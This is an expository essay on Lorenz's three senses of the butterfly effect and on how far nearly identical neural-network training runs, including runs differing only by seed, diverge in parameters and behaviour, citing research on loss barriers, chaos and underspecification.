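# Lorenz's three butterfly effects and small changes in AI training

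## What Lorenz's three butterfly effects are

The butterfly effect is the popular name for the idea that a very small change in a system can lead to a very large difference later. It goes back to Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied why weather forecasts fail. People now apply the phrase to far more than weather, including, more recently, the training of artificial intelligence. Two AI models whose training differs only in the starting random number, a handful of examples or one line of instructions can end up behaving differently.

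The phrase "butterfly effect" has three meanings in the scientific work that descends from Lorenz, and they refer to quite different claims. A training experiment that supports one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. So even if a small change in training can give a model a different character, "butterfly effect" may not be the right name for the result.

### Three meanings

Lorenz never numbered them. The classification comes from Shen, Pielke, Zeng and colleagues, who in *Three Kinds of Butterfly Effects within Lorenz Models* (2022) matched each meaning to one of his works: the first to a paper of 1963, the second to a talk of 1972 and the third to a paper of 1969. (The numbers do not follow the dates.)

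The first sense is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, meaning that nearly identical starting states come to differ greatly. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, demonstrated it with three equations for a fluid heated from below, and concluded that precise forecasts of the very distant future are impossible unless present conditions are known exactly. He had found the effect by accident a few years earlier, as he recalled in *The Essence of Chaos* (1993), while running a toy weather model with a dozen variables. To look more closely at one stretch of a run, he restarted the model with numbers from an earlier printout, which had rounded them to three decimal places. After about two months of simulated weather, the new figures looked nothing like the old ones, because the differences had roughly doubled every four simulated days.

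In Lorenz's sense, a system is chaotic only if smaller initial differences eventually grow as large as bigger ones do. Suppose a difference of one unit between two states grows to a hundred. In a chaotic system, a difference of a hundredth of a unit will also reach a hundred, only later. If it never gets beyond one unit, the system amplifies differences but is not chaotic. Lorenz's example was a pinball machine, where each pin multiplies a small difference in the ball's direction by about ten. If the game ends after seven pins, a change of a millionth of a degree has grown to ten degrees, but a change ten times smaller has reached only one degree. Lorenz considered the machine an imperfect example of chaos because the game ends before smaller changes can catch up. The same caveat applies to a training run, which also ends.

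In the second sense, a tiny disturbance causes a large, organised event far away. Lorenz asked in the title of his 1972 talk, *Predictability*, whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. The second sense is much more specific than sensitive dependence, which requires only that two weather histories drift apart, for example with rain on Tuesday in one and on Wednesday in the other. Lorenz's question is about a particular coherent event in a particular place, and a chain of causes linking it to one butterfly.

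Lorenz did not say whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He pointed out that a flap able to set off a tornado could equally well prevent one, and that nobody knew whether so local a disturbance would spread through calm air or cross the equator. He was still unsure in a 2008 lecture quoted by Shen and colleagues. They add that the flap's energy would have to pass from small motions to much larger ones and travel a great distance without losing its coherence, and that neither the 1963 nor the 1969 model can be used to check this. Three of them, Pielke, Shen and Zeng, have since concluded in *Butterfly effects* (2024) that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction dominates at the scale of a butterfly.

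Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, reached a milder conclusion. In a simplified computer model of turbulence, they introduced disturbances below the scale at which viscosity damps out motion. The disturbances typically shrank at first, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and then grew exponentially. The literal butterfly effect is therefore "theoretically possible", although the shrunken disturbance may be indistinguishable from the random jostling of molecules. Because the model doesn't represent location, the result bears on whether a flap's influence can survive but leaves open whether it could produce a tornado somewhere else.

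In the third sense, small-scale processes limit how far ahead one can predict, however small the initial error. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in certain fluids two almost identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". He calculated a limit of about an hour for individual clouds and a few weeks for the largest weather patterns. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, imagines a computer model with perfect observations that predicts storm systems seven days ahead, limited only by the coarseness of its grid. Repeatedly halving the grid spacing extends the forecast, but if errors at each newly included scale grow twice as fast as at the scale before, the forecast approaches fourteen days and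 never exceeds it.

A little mathematics separates this from ordinary sensitive dependence. In the first sense, a small error δ₀ grows with time roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby states separate. The time until the error reaches some tolerable maximum Δ is then

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The forecast time T grows slowly as the initial error δ₀ shrinks, but it has no upper bound. In Lorenz's toy model, where errors double about every four days, halving the initial error would extend the forecast by about four days, and cutting it a thousandfold would extend it by about forty. Under the third sense, each improvement adds less time than the one before, and the total cannot exceed a fixed limit. Valadão and colleagues remark that the 1969 claim contradicts the essence of the formula for T. In the long run, a forecaster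 would have reason to keep paying for better instruments if the formula holds, but not if the third sense does.

Of the three effects, Shen and colleagues consider sensitive dependence well accepted, treat the flap and the tornado as a metaphor, and describe acceptance of the limit on prediction as "on-going".

### The dispute over what Lorenz meant

In the usual account, which *Chaos at Fifty* (2013) follows, Lorenz discovered sensitive dependence and in 1972 illustrated it with a butterfly, which gave the effect its name. Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, calls this folklore. The 1963 equations do not describe how motions of different sizes act on one another, so they cannot show how uncertainty about small eddies spoils the forecast of a cyclone. Palmer reads the 1972 talk as an informal presentation of the 1969 result, with the butterfly standing for the limit on prediction. Palmer,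 Döring and Seregin (2014) had already named that limit in the title of their paper, *The real butterfly effect*. *Beyond chaos* (2025), a paper on turbulence, calls Palmer's historical case compelling.

All three senses of the butterfly effect appear in Lorenz's talk. He told his audience that small errors in the broad weather pattern double in about three days, that errors in the position of single clouds double in hours or less, and that the cloud errors then tend to contaminate the broad pattern. Halving the fine-scale error would therefore extend the forecast only by hours. This is his 1969 argument in plain words. He also restated his title question as whether the atmosphere is unstable to disturbances of small amplitude, which is much closer to sensitive dependence. He treated the effect of a single butterfly as a separate puzzle and left it unsolved.

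Lorenz's later recollections do not settle what he meant by the butterfly effect either. He wrote that before 1972 he had sometimes used a sea gull as a symbol for sensitive dependence. Philip Merilees, the session's convenor, put the butterfly in the talk's title when he had to submit it and could not check with Lorenz. Other people assumed that the butterfly shape of the plotted solutions to the 1963 equations was the source of the name, and Lorenz commented, "Perhaps it was." Palmer is probably right about the talk's main argument, but the sea gull makes it hard to accept the 2014 paper's stronger claim that sensitive dependence does not capture Lorenz's meaning at all.

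Shen and colleagues distinguish the talk from the 1969 paper, and they doubt that the 1969 model can support Palmer's claims. Its equations are linear, contain no friction, and rest on an approximation that gives unphysical results. They are also ill-conditioned, which means that small numerical errors can grow as they are solved. Some of the limit that Lorenz found might therefore come from the numerics and not from the fluid. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) had made a similar distinction in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, noting that scientists widely accept the theory of limited predictability, but the model behind it less so. In his 2014 paper, Palmer leaves open whether the full equations of fluid motion have the property, but he argues from atmospheric simulators and operational forecasts that something like it occurs in real weather, though only intermittently.

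The objections to the 1969 model matter less now than they did in 2022. Valadão and colleagues used an idealised model, but it is nonlinear and includes friction, so it does not share the defects that Shen and colleagues found in Lorenz's. It still has a limit on how far ahead one can forecast, roughly the time the largest eddies take to turn over once. Forecasting beyond that limit would require initial errors so small that the thermal motion of molecules would swamp them.

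### How training works

The AI models here are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). A large language model, the kind that powers a chatbot, has billions of them. Before training, these parameters are random and the model's output is gibberish.

Training changes the parameters in a long series of small steps. At each step the training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number for how far the model's outputs fall short of the desired ones. It then works out in which direction to move each parameter so that the loss goes down, and moves them all slightly that way. In its simplest form the update step is

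new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss.

The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, and the learning rate sets the size of each update. A training run is a complete sequence of these updates, from a starting point to a finished model.

The computer generates a training run's random choices from a number called the seed. These choices set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The order matters because each update starts from the result of the previous one. Runs with exactly the same seed, data, settings and arithmetic produce exactly the same model. Such a run is deterministic in Lorenz's sense, because only one thing can happen next. It is also what he called a mapping, a system that changes in separate steps, unlike the weather, which changes continuously.

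Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as examples of good answers to customers' questions. Because fine-tuning starts from a trained network, a new seed at this stage mainly changes the order of the data.

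People loosely call a model's dispositions its character. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, and researchers measure it as a rate, such as flattering the user in 30 out of 100 conversations. One strange answer does not establish a disposition, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time.

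### What each sense would require of training

The meteorologists defined their terms for fluids, so applying them to training takes some judgement. For sensitive dependence, the obvious counterpart of the weather's state is the full set of parameters, and the counterpart of time is the number of updates. Changing the seed at the start of pre-training is then a large change, because it replaces every random starting value with an unrelated one. The two runs begin far apart, so finding them far apart at the end is no evidence of sensitive dependence. A proper test changes the parameters very slightly and leaves everything else alone. The change can come in the middle of a run, since Lorenz allowed "initial conditions" to mean the conditions at the start of any period an investigator wants to study.

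Changing the examples, or a line of instructions that accompanies them, is a different kind of intervention because it changes how training updates the parameters. If the change affects only one step, it amounts to a small nudge to the parameters at that step. If it affects every step, it is more like a lasting change in the heating that drives the weather than a slight error in today's wind, so a large difference at the end would be much less surprising.

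Distance has no literal meaning inside a training run, so the second sense needs a substitute for the distance between Brazil and Texas. The natural substitute is subject matter. The changed examples deal with a narrow topic, and the model's behaviour changes on unrelated questions. The new behaviour must also be coherent, as a tornado is, and not a scatter of unrelated altered answers. To show that the content of the change was the cause, an experimenter needs a neutral control change of the same size and form, without the content thought to matter. If the control has the same effect, that content was not responsible.

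To test for the third sense, an experimenter has to make the perturbation smaller again and again and record how long the runs stay close each time. A single large divergence is not enough. If each reduction adds a similar amount of time, that suggests ordinary sensitive dependence. If the added time shrinks towards zero, that suggests a ceiling on how long the runs can stay close. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which limits how small a perturbation can be, so a ceiling that appears only at the smallest possible size could be an artefact of the arithmetic.

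| Sense | What one perturbs | What changes | What one would have to observe in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: sensitive dependence (1963) | The starting state, by a minute amount | The whole later course of the system | Runs with the same data and settings and almost the same parameters separate exponentially, and a smaller nudge only delays the separation |
| Second: a distant, organised event (1972) | One small, local thing | A large, coherent event somewhere else | A small change on one topic produces a consistent disposition on unrelated prompts, and a neutral control change does not |
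| Third: a limit on prediction (1969) | The finest details, by ever smaller amounts | How far ahead anyone can predict the large-scale outcome | The number of updates over which one can predict the model's behaviour stops growing, however small the perturbation becomes |

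## Do nearly identical training runs drift apart?

Sensitive dependence is the simplest of the three butterfly effects to test in training. If the parameters start out random, a tiny change to one of them is enough to send two otherwise identical runs to different solutions. It is harder to say whether this makes training chaotic, because chaos involves more than separation, and the separation researchers have measured does not always grow exponentially.

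### Lorenz's equations and the prediction horizon

Lorenz's 1963 model reduces a layer of fluid heated from below to three numbers. X is the speed at which the fluid turns over, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z is the amount by which the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. They change over time according to

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y

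dZ/dt = XY − bZ

where the constants σ, r and b stand for a property of the fluid, the strength of the heating and the shape of the overturning cells. Lorenz used σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3. Apart from the products XZ and XY the equations are linear, and without those products the motion would grow for ever.

In Lorenz's equations, the values of X, Y and Z at one moment determine all later values. In *Three Kinds of Butterfly Effects within Lorenz Models*, Shen and colleagues solved the equations twice, adding 10⁻¹⁰ (one ten-billionth) to the starting state the second time. The two curves for Y coincide at first but later look very different.

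The growing error δ₀ e^(λT) reaches the tolerable maximum Δ at the horizon T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). With Lorenz's constants, λ is about 0.906 per unit of model time, so each halving of the initial error extends the horizon by (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.77 units. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of 10, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a horizon of 28.0 units, half that error gives 28.7, and a quarter gives 29.5. These are averages, so a particular pair of runs may separate somewhat earlier or later.

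Exponential separation alone does not make a system chaotic. The balances of two savings accounts with slightly different deposits separate exponentially under compound interest, but they are not chaotic. In Lorenz's model, X, Y and Z also stay within a finite region and keep returning close to earlier states without exactly repeating them. For this reason, Shen and colleagues object to a popular comparison between chaos and the verse in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. The damage in the verse only grows, whereas differences in the model sometimes grow and sometimes shrink. Lorenz said in 2008 that he did not think the verse described true chaos.

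### How one update changes a small difference

A training run fits the same framework. Let θₜ be the list of all the network's parameters after t updates, and let ξₜ be the random choices that the computer makes at that step, such as which examples go into the batch. One update is then a map from parameters to parameters,

θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, ξₜ),

and training applies F again and again.

A network with a single parameter w is enough to show what can happen. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, used the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has two lowest points, at w = −1 and w = 1. The gradient is w³ − w, so with learning rate η each update is

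new w = w − η(w³ − w).

When η is small, w settles into one of the two low points and stays there. As η increases, each update overshoots, and w cycles among two values, then four, then eight. At still larger learning rates, w wanders without repeating, and the Lyapunov exponent is positive. Plain gradient descent on one number can therefore be chaotic, but only if the steps are big enough.

How big is big enough depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the slope changes as w moves. Take two copies of the network that differ by a tiny amount δ at a point where the curvature is h. After one update they differ by

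new δ = (1 − ηh) δ.

With η = 0.1 and h = 5, each update halves the difference. With h = 25, the difference changes sign and grows by half, because both copies overshoot the low point by more than their distance from it. With h = −1, where the loss curves downwards like the top of a hill, the difference grows by a tenth. So differences shrink when the curvature is between 0 and 2/η, and grow when it is negative or above 2/η. In the one-parameter example, the curvature at both low points is 2, so w can't settle at either once η exceeds 1.

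A real network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and at any one step the same rule applies separately along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Sensitive dependence could therefore come from overshooting in the steepest directions when the learning rate is high, or from negative curvature, which can push runs apart at any learning rate.

### Copying a network and nudging one copy

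The most direct test comes from Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, who call their method a spawn-and-perturb experiment. It has five steps:

1. Choose a starting network, either with random parameters or already trained on another task.
2. Train it for a chosen number of updates, which can be zero.
3. Copy it, and add a small perturbation to the parameters of one copy.
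4. Train both copies to the end with the same data, in the same order, with the same random choices.
5. Measure how different the two finished networks are.

As a check, Altıntaş and colleagues also trained pairs without a nudge, and the two networks in each pair came out identical. Any difference between the finished networks must therefore come from the nudge. In earlier experiments, the two copies received different random batches from the moment of copying, so the disturbance continued throughout training. Using a single nudge makes it possible to separate the training procedure's own sensitivity from the effect of continuing noise, and the nudge can be much smaller or larger than the noise of ordinary training.

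Altıntaş and colleagues nudged the network in two ways. One nudge imitated a single extra update on a fresh batch of examples, which pushes the network in a direction it might well have taken anyway. The other added random noise in all directions. They measured both nudges as a percentage of the overall size of the network's random starting parameters.

They measured the difference between the finished networks in several ways, because distance between parameters can mislead. Two networks may lie far apart and still do the same thing, or lie close together and differ in a way that matters. The second measure is the loss barrier. It involves mixing the two networks' parameters in varying proportions, for example half and half, and computing the loss of each mixture. In symbols, for finished networks θ and θ′ with loss L, it is the largest value, over all proportions a between 0 and 1, of

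L(aθ + (1 − a)θ′) − aL(θ) − (1 − a)L(θ′).

If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst mixture of their weights has a loss of 1.6, the barrier is 1.5. If the barrier is near zero, the networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. A high barrier means they reached different solutions, and the loss rises along the straight line between them.

A high barrier could appear even between two runs that learned the same thing. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the list of parameters but not the network's outputs, so the two networks might differ only in the order of their neurons. To check for this, Altıntaş and colleagues used an algorithm that reorders one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, then computed the barrier again.

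Finally, they compared the networks' internal representations, the patterns of activity inside a network as it processes an input. They fed both networks the same 1,000 test inputs and compared the outputs of the last main block of layers. The score is an angle, from 0 degrees for perfectly similar representations to 90 degrees for completely dissimilar ones.

### One changed weight

The main experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, for 25,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. A nudge at the very start of training, 0.01% of the weights' starting size, reliably produced large barriers. Altıntaş and colleagues then applied a nudge of that relative size to fewer and fewer parameters, and the barriers remained even when they changed only one weight. A change this small is well below the rounding noise that ordinary computing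 hardware can introduce.

The sensitivity fades quickly. The same nudges produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way into training, after 125 updates. Halfway through, only nudges of about 10% of the starting size still produced a barrier. At the start, the direction of the nudge made little difference, so the instability comes mainly from the state of the untrained network. Later, the networks were disturbed less by random noise than by a nudge that imitated a training step.

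Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. Altıntaş, Kwok and Rolnick had conjectured in a 2024 workshop paper, *The Butterfly Effect*, that a network's sensitivity is related to how easily its neurons change places. The 2025 experiments showed only a weak correlation between the two in ResNets. The matching algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best reordering, so a better one might still remove some of the barriers. But similar algorithms do lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting parameters, and that ought to be harder than doing so for the networks here, which began as near-perfect copies.

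Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar internal representations, and averaging the outputs of two dissimilar ResNets gave better test accuracy than averaging those of two similar ones. Averaging helps most when networks make different mistakes, so the dissimilar pairs had probably learned somewhat different functions. Even so, the networks performed about equally well, with average test accuracy between 88% and 90% in every configuration.

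Some training choices make early training less sensitive to small changes. Wider networks with fewer layers were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more gradually at the beginning, a practice called warm-up. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barriers. The evidence on batch size and weight decay, a common way of keeping parameters small, is unusable because the paper's main text and appendix report opposite effects for both.

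Ordinary training is probably more sensitive than these experiments suggest. When Altıntaş and colleagues repeated the older design, in which the copies receive different batches from the moment they are made, the barriers were at least as high as those from a single nudge of comparable size.

### Networks that have already been trained

Most of the small changes that developers worry about happen in fine-tuning, where runs drift apart much less. Altıntaş and colleagues trained a larger image network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started fine-tuning from a checkpoint late in the CIFAR-100 training, nudges of up to 1% left barriers of practically zero. Overall, they found that trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones.

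In the same experiment, after a nudge of 0.001% near the beginning of fine-tuning, the parameters of the two finished networks were 39.4 units apart. Nudges a hundred and a thousand times larger left them 39.5 and 40.4 units apart. The final distance hardly depended on the size of the nudge, and the barrier was zero in each case. Small differences caught up with larger ones before the run ended, which doesn't happen in Lorenz's pinball machine, so by his test the parameters are highly sensitive. Yet the runs end in the same basin, and they seem to drift apart mostly in directions that make little difference to the loss. A claim that fine-tuning is or isn't sensitive to small changes therefore means little unless one says what is being compared.

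More pre-training does not always make language models more stable. Altıntaş and colleagues took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of reproductions of Google's early language model BERT, from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million updates into pre-training and fine-tuned them on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and whether one sentence follows from another, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. They saw the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model with a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems.

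Altıntaş and colleagues suspect overfitting is the cause, because a model that has adapted too closely to its pre-training text may become brittle when the task changes. This is speculation, and each fine-tuning result averages only two runs. An image model that had received an extra round of training also had barriers about ten times higher than its counterpart, which suggests that the effect is not limited to language models. The results do rule out a general rule that longer pre-training makes fine-tuning more stable.

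### Lyapunov exponents and the edge of stability

The case for calling training chaotic predates the spawn-and-perturb experiment and began with work on curvature. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the full dataset at every update and tracked the sharpness, their term for the curvature in the steepest direction. The sharpness rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that threshold. With a learning rate of 0.01, for instance, it climbed to 200. The loss became jumpy at that point but kept falling over longer periods. When they cut the learning rate partway through training, the threshold rose, and the sharpness immediately began to climb again until it reached the new threshold.

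The threshold 2/η is also the point at which small differences in the steepest direction stop shrinking and start to grow, so a network at the edge of stability is on the border between the two. This falls somewhat short of chaos, because a difference at exactly 2/η flips its sign at every update but keeps its size. Cohen and colleagues studied whether gradient descent stays stable, not whether two nearby runs stay together.

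In *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022) studied networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of updating on random batches. The networks were small enough to compute the full set of curvatures at every update. The Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby runs separate, were positive at the start of training and fell towards zero as it went on. Almost all of the amplification came from negative curvature, and hardly any from overshooting. When Herrmann and colleagues removed the negatively curved directions from each update, the networks learned far less well. The directions that separate nearby runs seem to be the same ones the network needs to improve.

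They also nudged the starting parameters and measured the distance between the runs. The distance kept growing slowly even after accuracy had peaked, and a steady drift combined with a random walk described this growth well. So the runs separated exponentially for only a short time, then slowly for much longer. The nudges in these tests were fairly large because smaller ones gave erratic results, probably due to numerical error.

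A group of physicists in Mallorca found the clearest exponential growth. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, reported hints of both regular and chaotic behaviour in a network with 83 parameters, depending on the learning rate. In the 2025 work, Jiménez-González and colleagues used a network with about 50,000 parameters that learns to recognise handwritten digits. They changed every parameter by a random amount of at most 10⁻⁸ and used the full dataset for every update. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between the runs grew exponentially for about 30 updates and then levelled off. The average exponent was about 0.68 per update, so by the horizon formula, halving the initial change should delay the separation by only about one update.

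At small learning rates, nearly identical runs did not separate exponentially. The transition to exponential separation lay between learning rates of about 1 and 10, far above the 0.01 that Jiménez-González and colleagues give as an ordinary rate. Training was fastest at about 7.5, roughly where almost every starting point began to show exponential separation, and they suggest that a little chaos helps the network explore. The pattern also appeared with other datasets and types of network. But all of these experiments used a constant learning rate and no random batches, a setup that developers rarely use.

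A follow-up paper, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), gives an example in which the burst of exponential separation ended after 24 updates. Each run then settled near its own final point. Runs that started from nearly the same point ended close together when the learning rate was below about 7.5, and were much more scattered when it was higher.

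None of these networks is nearly as large as a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which examined the pre-training of language models with up to 787 million parameters. They measured the curvature of the loss at various checkpoints and simulated how training would proceed if that curvature stayed fixed. Negative curvature was always present, and it made the simulated training blow up at any learning rate, while the real training stayed stable. Training was also commonly at the edge of stability, but not when batches were very small or when the learning rate became small enough, as it does towards the end of a typical run.

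Both sources of amplification therefore exist in realistic language models. The curvature at a single checkpoint doesn't determine how far two nearby runs would separate, because the directions of growth may change before a difference builds up. The negative curvature that Cai and colleagues found was also weak, generally less than a tenth as strong as the curvature in the steepest direction.

### Does training deserve the word "chaos"?

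The result hardest to reconcile with the chaotic reading comes from Altıntaş and colleagues' paper, which is named after the butterfly effect. They tracked the distance and the barrier between their ResNet-20 pairs through training, and neither grew exponentially. The curves for nudges of different sizes were also nearly indistinguishable. Under the horizon formula, the pair with the smaller nudge should have lagged behind.

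This is weaker evidence against chaos than it first appears. The exponential law that Altıntaş and colleagues tested is an upper limit on the separation, and it assumes that the difference is still tiny. Once two runs are far apart, we shouldn't expect exponential growth, in training or in the weather. A short burst of exponential growth at the start could also be too brief to see on a graph of 25,000 updates. In the digit-recognition network the burst lasted about 30 updates, and Herrmann and colleagues found a brief exponential phase before a slow drift. If something similar happened in ResNet-20, the separation caused by small nudges would catch up with that caused by large ones almost at once, and the curves would nearly coincide, as they did. This is an inference from different networks with different learning rates. Measuring the first few hundred updates closely, with nudges of several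 sizes, would show whether it is correct.

Another objection is that no ordinary training run is chaotic if the Lyapunov exponent is strictly defined, as an average over unlimited time. Training ends, and its steps usually shrink before then. If the learning rate falls to zero, the parameters stop moving and differences between runs stop growing, so the long-run exponent cannot be positive.

A rough calculation shows that a finite run with shrinking steps leaves plenty of room for early differences to grow. Along a direction with constant negative curvature −c, each update multiplies a difference by 1 + ηc, where η is the learning rate. Over a whole run, the difference can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^(cS), where S is the sum of the learning rates over all updates. In the ResNet-20 experiments, the learning rate rose to 0.1 over the first 2% of training and then fell linearly.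 If it reached zero at the end, S was about 1,250. Even a slight negative curvature of c = 0.01 would then allow a difference to grow about 270,000-fold. For a difference introduced halfway through, only about a quarter of S remains, and the limit is about 24-fold. Real curvature is never so constant, and the calculation ignores refinements such as momentum.

At 0.5% of the way into training, the network was already much less sensitive than at the start. Shrinking steps cannot explain this, because the learning rate was still rising and more than 99% of S was still to come. Something about the network itself must have changed in the first 125 updates.

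Training's lack of recurrence is a stronger reason not to call it chaotic than its finite length. Lorenz's fluid keeps coming back close to earlier states, and the weather does so at least loosely. A normal training run goes from random parameters to useful ones, and there is no reason to expect it to return. Training can have all the marks of chaos under special conditions. *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) reports a chaotic attractor, a bounded set of states on which the motion never settles, in a network with four weights trained on eight data points at a constant learning rate of 2.5. Differences there doubled about every four and a half updates.

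Jiménez-González and colleagues' term "chaotic transient" fits the evidence better. It describes a system that amplifies small differences for a while and then settles. Sensitive dependence is well supported for ordinary training from random parameters, even without the exponential law, because changing one weight can change which solution the network reaches. For fine-tuning, whether nearly identical runs drift apart depends on the model and the measure. The parameters may drift equally far apart after a large or a tiny change, while the networks remain in the same basin.

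## Do runs that differ only by seed behave differently?

Models trained with different seeds usually score almost the same on a standard test, but they can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Some skills appear fully with one seed and not at all with another. Dispositions such as refusing harmful requests also vary with the seed, though the choice of training data affects how often a model refuses about as much as the seed does.

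### Why equal test scores do not settle the matter

The loss barriers that Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues measured show whether two runs reached different solutions, but different solutions can still give the same answers. Comparing the models' scores on a standard test of unseen questions can miss differences in behavior, because the test draws its questions from the same source as the training examples. It leaves out the unfamiliar inputs on which two models are most likely to differ.

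McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer. On new sentence pairs from the same dataset, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs on average.

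McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped: "the nurse phoned the plumber" doesn't imply "the plumber phoned the nurse". On pairs like these, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. But when the first sentence was in the passive voice, all 100 copies almost always followed the shortcut and got the answer wrong.

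*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. An arbitrary detail such as the seed then determines which of these models a run produces. Flawed data, by contrast, can push every run toward the same mistake. If doctors have marked the suspicious spots in a set of skin photographs with ink, for example, relying on the ink helps a model do well on those photographs whatever the seed. BERT's consistent failure on passive sentences looks more like a problem with the data, while its erratic performance on swapped subjects and objects looks more like underspecification.

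D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, so both pairs fit the early case numbers equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infectious with the first pair and under 5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D by gradient descent, the starting guess for D determined which forecast they got.

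They found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained the image network ResNet-50 with 50 different seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was only 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. They also pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on the ordinary test stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some models relied on stereotypes much more than others, despite having similar test scores.

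### When the variation is only noise

Some of the variation between seeds doesn't reflect the quality of the models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image network 60,000 times on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. To check whether the best runs had produced better models, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

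Each image has its own probability of being misclassified, and errors on different images are almost independent. For instance, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, about 22.0% of runs should get both right, and 21.8% did. A run's test score is therefore like the number of heads from tossing 10,000 coins, each weighted differently. This randomness alone predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. With this noise subtracted, the networks' true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

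Two runs that differ only by seed give different answers for particular photographs, but neither is noticeably better overall. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on a range of language tasks. It found that results varied widely on some tasks, but no seed was consistently better than the others, including 42, which many practitioners believe is lucky.

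Jordan's result holds for test images that resemble the training images, so Jordan and D'Amour disagree less than they seem to. When Jordan applied the same correction to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT was another exception, with a true standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version. Jordan could not explain why differences appear on unfamiliar data. Underspecification offers at least a partial explanation, because the training data constrain what a model does with familiar inputs but not what it does with unfamiliar ones.

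### Separating runs from samples

A chatbot's random choice of words adds a further source of noise when researchers measure a disposition. Suppose researchers collect n independent answers from each run and record how often it refuses. If p is the average refusal rate over all the runs, then

observed variance between runs ≈ true variance between runs + p(1 − p)/n.

The last term is sampling noise. It would make the measured rates differ even if every run had produced exactly the same model.

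Suppose we ask ten runs 100 questions each, and they refuse 30% of them on average. Sampling noise alone gives each run's measured refusal rate a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 / 100 = 0.0021, or a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the ten measured rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 0.0025. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0004, so the true rates have a standard deviation of only about 2 points. If the measured standard deviation is 12 points instead, that of the true rates is about 11, and most of the variation reflects real differences between runs.

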